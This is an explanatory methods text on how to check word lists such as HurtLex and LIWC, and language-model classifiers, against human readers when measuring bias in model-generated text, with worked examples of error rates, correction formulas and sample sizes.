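In English, HurtLex flagged harmless sentences more often than hateful ones. Its recall (Se) was 0.393 and its specificity (Sp) was 0.473, so the factor Se + Sp − 1 is −0.134. When this factor is negative, the measured difference between two groups is in the opposite direction to the real one. If these error rates applied to texts about two groups, and one group received 20 percentage points more implicit hate, its measured rate would be 2.7 points lower than the other group's.

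This was a very hard test for a word list, because the hateful sentences contained no open insults and the harmless ones looked like hate speech. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well HurtLex finds ordinary abuse. Sabadin and colleagues also have an interest in the result, since all three work for or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour. However, the list, the test sentences and the researchers' code are all public.

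HurtLex caught some implicit hate mainly because it lists words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black" in English and the words for Black people and disabled people in Mandarin. The same words caused its false positives, so deleting them would also lose correct matches. Putting the very common words back didn't help either, because HurtLex then missed fewer hateful English sentences (45.7%) but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones.

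Identity words are a serious source of differential error in a study of bias, because a text about a minority usually has to name that minority. Suppose a model writes 1,000 friendly stories about gay couples and 1,000 about straight couples. The word "gay" appears in 700 of the first set and none of the second, since writers rarely mention that a couple is straight. A list that includes "gay" and makes no other errors flags 70% of the stories about gay couples as offensive and none of the others, so its specificity is 30% for the first set and 100% for the second.

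HONEST avoids part of this problem because the template names the group and the program checks only the completion. But "he is gay" still counts as hurtful when the model supplies "gay". Nozza and colleagues concede that this sentence is not necessarily hurtful, but argue that a model should not offer a sexual orientation as its first choice in a general-purpose sentence. That criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the completion is an insult.

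Native speakers don't necessarily remove such words. The cleaned Greek list by Stamou and colleagues includes "Jew", "homosexual" and "lesbian", because people use them as insults.

The Hindi result shows that a list can look fair because it detects nothing. The test sentences were in Latin script, as is common online, while HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so nothing matched. Anyone who looked only at false positives would conclude that HurtLex worked best for Hindi speakers. The same mismatch would give a model a perfect HONEST score of zero.

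### From 301 terms to 923

Adding synonyms automatically, like translation, is a quick way to get a large list. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, built a list of stereotypes about gender, religion, marriage and children in South Asia. (Purdah is the practice of secluding or veiling women.) They took 301 terms from research on these subjects, such as "barren" for married people without children, and added 41 by hand. A program then looked up synonyms in WordNet and kept those that a language-processing tool rated as similar enough in meaning. The final list had 923 terms, 63% of which came from this automatic step.

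Each of the original 301 terms can be traced to a published study, unlike the 581 added automatically. Rinki and colleagues noticed that the synonyms for "orthodox", a term they had linked to Muslims, included words about Judaism, so they replaced "orthodox" with "traditional". But they describe no systematic review of the added terms, and they used no outside annotators. They acknowledge that some synonyms may be irrelevant and leave expert validation to future work.

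The researchers used the list to score stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies that a model had written in ten languages. The program counted the list's terms in English machine translations of these texts. The researchers had checked 10 to 20 translations per language.

Even some of the original terms are hard to interpret. The list includes positive stereotypes, so "happy" and "kind" raise the bias score of a married person. The researchers also assigned terms to particular identities, such as "clean" and "laundry" to women and "car" and "repair" to men. Each female identity has 234 to 376 terms, and each male identity has 139 to 239.

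In the six Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi and Urdu, to-do lists for women scored 0.307 on average and those for men 0.043. If the program counted only the terms assigned to the person described, as the formula seems to imply, "clean the house" would raise a woman's score but not a man's, even if their to-do lists were identical. This probably doesn't explain all of the sevenfold gap, because the model did associate Hindu women with the word "housewife". Scoring every text with the same combined list would show how much of the gap remains.

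### What lists are still good for

Word lists give reproducible scores, whereas a company can change its classifier at any time. Anyone can also spot a word list's mistakes, such as counting "mozzarella" as an insult, without access to a model's inner workings.

Word lists can also contain local knowledge that general classifiers may lack. In Bulgarian, "pumpkin" is a rude word for someone's head, and in Greek, calling someone a "plant" means they are a nerd. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag "housewife" in a to-do list, but a word list based on research about South Asian families can include it.

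More advanced systems don't remove the need for such knowledge. Sabadin and colleagues also tested three guard models, which are language models that screen text for harmful content. In English, these separated hateful from harmless sentences fairly well, scoring 0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In Arabic they scored only 0.55 to 0.59, while individual native speakers averaged 0.86. The translated Arabic HurtLex was no better, since it detected none of the implicit hate. These results are a reason to prefer lists that local experts build or correct.

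HurtLex has worked well as one input to a trained classifier. Bassignana and colleagues report that a team using its categories this way came first in both English and Spanish in a 2018 contest to detect misogynous tweets. Such a classifier learns from labelled tweets which categories are informative and can give the others little weight. HONEST gives every entry the same weight, so with the uncleaned Bulgarian list, "entrepreneur" would count as much as the worst slur.

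## Checking a word list against human readers

A native speaker can spot some errors from the word list alone, such as "entrepreneur" on a list of Bulgarian insults. But to find out how often a list is right, people have to read the texts it scored and judge for themselves which words or passages count. McDonnell, Owen and Bantum (2020) did this for three editions of LIWC in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*.

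### Three editions of LIWC and 165,754 words

The texts came from 63 women with breast cancer, who wrote 165,754 words in an online support group. Two trained coders had already coded them for Bantum and Owen's earlier test of the 2001 edition. Working independently, the coders looked for emotion in each sentence, taking the context into account. When they found some, they picked the word that expressed it most strongly and assigned it to a category such as anxiety or sadness. They had to separate emotional from physical states, so a remark that chemotherapy was "physically exhausting" did not count. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

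The coders marked 1.8% of the words as emotional. All three editions of LIWC counted far more:

| | LIWC 2001 | LIWC 2007 | LIWC 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words counted as emotion | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Recall | 85.8% | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Precision | 32.6% | 26.8% | 27.0% |
| Precision, anxiety only | 64.0% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

McDonnell and colleagues expected the 2015 edition to do best. Its dictionary was nearly three times as large as the 2001 edition's, and since 2007 LIWC had also counted words such as "confident", "champ" and "resolve" as emotional. But the 2001 edition already found most of the words the coders had marked, so a larger dictionary could add little. Based on the rates in the table, the 2015 edition found about 140 more of the coders' words but made nearly 2,000 more false matches, so only about one in 15 of the additional matches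 was correct.

The coding rule probably makes LIWC look worse than it is. If a woman wrote that she was scared and worried, the coders may have marked only the stronger word, and LIWC's match on the other word would count as an error. This would penalise a larger dictionary more, because it finds more words in the same sentence. The coders also used the categories of the 2001 edition, which may have favoured that edition.

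The coders' own agreement gives a sense of how well any program could do. McDonnell and colleagues report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance matters here because two people who each marked 1.8% of the words at random would agree on 96.5% of them. Kappa was 0.80 for the two main coders and 0.69 for a second pair, who read a third of the text. If these figures compare emotional with unemotional words, each main coder marked about 80% of the words that the other marked, and in the second pair the overlap was about 70%. LIWC's precision of 27% is far below both.

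### Why precision falls when the property is rare

Precision depends on both the word list and how common the property is in the text. Of every 1,000 words in the support group's text, 18 were emotional, and LIWC 2015 found 16 of them. It also counted 44 of the other 982 words as emotional, so only 16 of its 60 matches were correct.

In a text with half as much emotion and the same error rates, LIWC would make 8 correct matches and 45 false ones, and precision would fall to 15%. McDonnell and colleagues expect a similar drop in other settings, because people with cancer tend to express more emotion than healthy people. A precision figure from one kind of text therefore doesn't apply to another, even if the list's recall and specificity do.

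If two groups had these same error rates, LIWC 2015 would report true rates of 2% and 1% as 6.2% and 5.4%. The difference would shrink by only 14%, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.16. If specificity were 95.5% for one group and 94.5% for the other, that alone would create a gap of about one percentage point, larger than the measured gap in this example. This is a reason to estimate error rates separately for each group in a study of bias, although the cancer study did not need to.

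### The opposite errors on an extremist forum

Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, tested the newer LIWC-22 on 2,771 words by eight users of a white nationalist forum. They checked its matches by hand in 15 categories, including these:

| Category | Matches | Correct | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 55 | 54 | 38 | 98% | 59% |
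| Anger | 10 | 10 | 14 | 100% | 42% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 280 | 139 | 1 | 50% | 99% |
| "They" and related forms | 87 | 87 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

For emotion, this is the reverse of the cancer study, where recall was high and precision was low. The two studies used different texts and editions, and they also defined a correct match differently. Hunter and Grant counted a match as wrong only if the writer used the word in another sense or grammatical role. The cancer coders applied a much stricter test, asking whether the woman was expressing an emotion in that sentence and which word expressed it best.

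Hunter and Grant were stricter about omissions. They counted a word as missed if it was close in meaning to a listed entry. For example, LIWC's power category includes "battle" and "confrontation" but not "fight", so each relevant use of "fight" lowered recall. They acknowledge that another team might have counted more words.

LIWC missed some words for technical reasons. Its dictionary misspelled a racial slur, so the program never matched the correct spelling. The program also counted "civil war" as a phrase in the power category, which prevented "war" from counting as an emotionally charged word.

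A perfect score on only ten anger matches is compatible with a true precision of about 70%. Hunter and Grant accept this limitation and argue that a small sample can reveal a problem but cannot show that a program works well.

LIWC detected "they" and its forms with perfect precision and recall. Researchers who study extremism have used the word as a sign of "us versus them" thinking, but the forum's users also referred to other groups by name or with slurs. Those references made up 2.6% to 7.3% of each user's words, while "they" and its forms made up 1% to 5%. A researcher who counted only the pronouns would miss much of the hostility towards outsiders.

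### Entries, matches and group differences

People can approve a word list without seeing it applied. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, describe a system in which a language model proposes words for groups such as women, Muslims or old people. Human reviewers then check the words against six criteria. For instance, each word must be spelled correctly and refer unambiguously to the group. "Nurse" fails as a word for women because it is only associated with them.

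Such a review would have caught the misspelled "implusive" on the lists for Kelly and Joseph, but it cannot show how a model uses a word. Someone has to read the matches in context to find that out. For example, a reviewer might approve "senior" as a word for an older person, but most of its matches in a set of job references might be "senior engineer".

Even if every match is correct, the measured difference between groups may be wrong. Suppose a model describes men as "ambitious" and women as "trailblazers", and only "ambitious" is on the list. The count of agentic words will then be higher for men, although the texts present both groups as high achievers. To test the difference, researchers need to have readers judge texts about both groups, including passages without a match, and compare the gap in those judgments with the gap in the word counts.

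In *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023) credit an earlier study with validating lists of agentic and communal words. They describe five other lists for recommendation letters, covering ability, standout, research, teaching and grindstone words, as "not yet validated". Grindstone words, such as "hardworking", can imply that effort makes up for a lack of talent. Ability and standout were among the nine categories that Wan and colleagues reported for ChatGPT's letters in the same year. Validating a list on letters by human referees would not show that it works on a chatbot's letters, because the chatbot's stock phrases may be different.

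In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) published 23,679 prompts, taken from the beginnings of Wikipedia texts, for a model to continue. They scored the generated continuations with several automatic measures, including a count of gendered words, and compared the scores with the majority labels of crowd workers. They hid the names of the people described so that a worker could not label a text feminine just because of a name like Mary. They also warn against treating the workers' labels as the truth.

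Measures that each seem reasonable can give conflicting results about a group difference. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) measured toxicity, sentiment and regard (how favourably a text presents a group) in GPT-2's continuations of the BOLD prompts about gender. Each measure led to a different conclusion about whether GPT-2 was biased and whether longer continuations increased the bias. Toxicity scores suggested a marked gap between women and men at lengths where sentiment scores did not. Asking people to label "bias" would not resolve such a conflict unless the researcher first decided which of these properties mattered.

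### Planning a check for generated text

Suppose a researcher has 20,000 sentences from model-written recommendation letters, half about men and half about women, and wants to know whether the letters present men as more agentic. The researcher should write down a definition of "agentic" before anyone looks at the list's matches. The definition has to settle cases such as "I can confidently say", where the confident person is the referee, and "actively involved in charity", which is both active and communal. It should also state whether the coders label words, sentences or whole letters. A trial on a few dozen sentences will show where the rules are unclear, and the researcher should not use those sentences again.

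The coders then need random samples of matched and unmatched sentences from each group. Researchers can use the matched sentences to estimate how many of the list's matches are wrong, but they need the unmatched ones to find what it misses. Mixing the two kinds without telling the coders which is which keeps the list from influencing their judgment.

Coders should not know the candidate's gender if the researcher can hide it. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral placeholders removes the obvious signs, though words such as "actress" or "mother" may remain. Sometimes coders need to know the gender to judge a phrase, because it can be patronising about a woman and ordinary about a man. In that case, half of the coders can read the original sentence and half a version with the gender changed. If the two halves give different labels, the coders' expectations have affected the result.

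A similar swap can test an automatic classifier. In *Assessing Bias in Metric Models for LLM Open-Ended Generation Bias Benchmarks*, Demchak, Guan and colleagues changed the group named at the start of stereotyped texts and measured how the classifiers' predictions changed. They warn that biases in the classifiers used with benchmarks such as BOLD can lead to unfair conclusions about the language models being evaluated.

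At least two coders should label each sentence independently, and the researcher should calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences. The researcher should report agreement separately for each group, since coders may find one group's letters harder to judge.

### How many sentences to read

The number of matches to read depends on how precisely the researcher wants to know the list's precision. For an expected precision P and a margin of error d, a 95% interval requires about

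n = 1.96² · P(1 − P) / d²

If the researcher expects a precision of 70% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, the sample size n is 3.84 · 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 matches. If 226 of them are correct, precision is 70%, with an interval from 65% to 75%. Each group needs its own sample of this size.

Suppose the coders read 323 matched and 400 unmatched sentences for each group, with these results:

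| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Matched by the list | 1,200 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Matched sentences that are agentic | 194 of 323 (60%) | 242 of 323 (75%) |
| Unmatched sentences that are agentic | 20 of 400 (5%) | 18 of 400 (4.5%) |
| Estimated true rate | 11.6% | 11.5% |

The last row combines the correct matches with the sentences that the list missed. If m is the share of sentences that the list matched, P its precision and u the share of unmatched sentences that are agentic, then

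true rate = m·P + (1 − m)·u

For men, the corrected rate is 0.12 · 0.60 + 0.88 · 0.05 = 0.116. The list flagged 20% more sentences as agentic for men than for women, but the corrected rates are almost equal. The list's recall, which is m·P divided by the corrected rate, is 62% for men and 65% for women.

However, the 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from about 2.7 percentage points in favour of women to 2.8 in favour of men. This range includes both zero and the two-point gap measured with the word list, so the check has not shown that the gap is false.

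More than nine-tenths of this uncertainty comes from the unmatched sentences, because each one that turns out to be agentic represents about 22 others that nobody read. Reading more matches would barely reduce the margin, but reading 4,000 unmatched sentences per group instead of 400 would reduce it to about 1.1 points.

Precision differs between groups in real text. In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) used 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, each containing a potentially stigmatizing word such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". Annotators had judged that 64.4% of the sentences cast the patient in a negative light, which is the precision of a simple keyword search. Precision was 71.5% for Black patients and 63.7% for White patients. If such a search matched equally often in both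 groups' records, its counts would be equal, but stigmatizing uses would be 12% more common in the records of Black patients.

These estimates apply only to the collection that the coders sampled. A new model may use "confidently" in a different stock phrase, and a biography, unlike a reference letter, has no referee expressing confidence in the subject. A new sample is therefore needed when the model or the type of text changes.

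### Language models as readers

Reading 8,000 unmatched sentences is a lot of work, so researchers may want to give the job to a language model. Chen and colleagues and two other teams tested this approach for finding stigmatizing language in medical records. They used small open models, with at most nine billion parameters, which can run on local computers without sending confidential records to an outside company. These models' accuracy is a poor guide to that of today's best models, but their sources of error are worth knowing.

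The main advantage of a language model over a word list is that it can use context. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, compared a keyword search with Llama-3 8B on notes about intensive care patients. The search cannot distinguish a "junky" cough from an insult, or a doctor who calls a patient drunk from one who is quoting the patient. On notes that contained at least one suspicious term, a version of the model trained on labelled notes had a macro F1 of 0.896, compared with 0.340 for the search.

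That comparison probably exaggerates the value of context. According to Sethi and colleagues, the keyword program split each note at the spaces and compared each piece with the list. If that description is literal, a two-word entry such as "alcohol abuse" could never match, and neither could "alcoholism" followed by a comma.

The search that originally selected the notes was better than the keyword program. It found 42,641 notes containing a listed term, and reviewers judged 38,552 of them stigmatizing. Flagging all 42,641 would give a macro F1 of about 0.95 on the full dataset. On the full test set, the keyword program scored 0.68, the untrained model with guidelines in its prompt scored 0.89, and the trained model scored 0.97.

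But the 0.95 is inflated too, because Sethi and colleagues labelled every note without a listed term as non-stigmatizing, so the search missed nothing by definition. An addiction specialist later reviewed notes that the models had apparently flagged by mistake. Of the trained model's 93 supposed errors, 10 did contain stigmatizing language, as did 22 of the untrained model's 186. Nobody knows how many other cases the labels missed, so a check has to include unmatched text.

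Language models, like word lists, perform worse when the language they are looking for is rare. In a second hospital's records, only 0.72% of 288,130 notes had the stigmatizing label. The trained model's macro F1 was 0.978 on a balanced sample of these notes and 0.759 on the full set. The lower score implies that a little over a third of the notes the model flagged had the label.

A model's settings can matter more than the choice between a model and a list. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two Llama models on 3,643 notes, with and without six labelled examples in the prompt. It also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The table shows the results at the lowest temperature. Its last column applies the error formula to two groups whose true rates differ by 20 percentage points.

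| Model and prompt | Recall | Specificity | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with examples | 94.1% | 47.4% | 8.3 points |
| 3B, with examples | 28.9% | 94.2% | 4.6 points |
| 8B, no examples | 15.2% | 98.3% | 2.7 points |
| 3B, no examples | 2.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

With the last setting, a study would find almost no difference between groups that differ greatly.

Xavier and colleagues also report that accuracy varied by type of note, from 55.8% for care plans to 69.4% for emergency department notes. Most of that gap arose because a larger share of the care plans were stigmatizing. The models detected 35% of stigmatizing care plans and 39% of stigmatizing emergency notes, and specificity was similar too. But they usually labelled notes "not stigmatizing", and that label was correct for two-thirds of the emergency notes and only 40% of the care plans. If 60% of the emergency notes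 had been stigmatizing, as with the care plans, accuracy on them would have been about 57%.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. Chen and colleagues tried four types of prompt on five models, and average accuracy ranged from 69.4% for a plain question to 80.7% for a prompt that named the suspicious word and listed typical features of stigmatizing language. The plain question gave an average F1 of 0.746, which is lower than the 0.784 that answering "stigmatizing" every time would have scored.

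The most accurate model may not be the best one for comparing groups. Chen and colleagues also trained several older models on 3,543 labelled sentences. The most accurate of these, RoBERTa, was right 94.5% of the time, but its recall for one age group differed by 10.8 percentage points from the middle of the range. When 64% of sentences are stigmatizing, that difference alone would change the group's measured rate by about 7 points. The largest such gap for the models that worked only from prompts was below 2 points.

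Language models used to detect bias therefore also need to be checked against human readers, and high agreement is not enough to show that they work. In *BiasAlert*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, then a leading model, matched human labels on only 61% of a set of Reddit comments, while their own detector matched 84%. When they applied the detector to continuations of BOLD prompts, crowd workers agreed with it more than 92% of the time. But it found little bias in those texts, so a program that never reported bias might have agreed with the workers about as often.

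A good model can still save a lot of reading. The correction formula works for a model's labels as well as a list's matches, and its estimate of the missed sentences is more precise when the model misses few. If 5% of the unflagged sentences are agentic, a sample of 400 estimates that share to within about 2.1 percentage points. If only 0.5% are, the margin is about 0.7 points. The researcher has to settle on the model, prompt and settings before drawing the sample, because changing any of them changes the error rates.

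### When readers disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the coders are harsher on one group, the corrected result will contain their bias instead of the list's.

High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out. A clinician and two research assistants annotated the discharge summaries, with an average kappa above 0.9. They shared a written framework, so the figure measures how consistently they applied it. Patients might judge the same language differently. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 10% of patients had felt judged or offended by something in their records.

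Some disagreements between readers come from slips, which discussion can fix. Others come from ambiguity in the text, such as whether "a force to be reckoned with" describes an assertive person or is just a compliment. A majority vote hides this ambiguity, because a sentence that three of five readers call agentic gets the same label as one that all five call agentic. Keeping the individual labels lets a researcher report how divided the readers were.

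McDonnell and colleagues suggest asking the writers what they meant to express. That could work for a support group, but a chatbot's letter has no human author, so the readers' interpretations are the only standard. The most useful test is to repeat the correction with each coder's labels separately. If the difference between women and men appears with one coder's labels but not another's, the researcher should publish both results and the sentences on which the coders disagreed.
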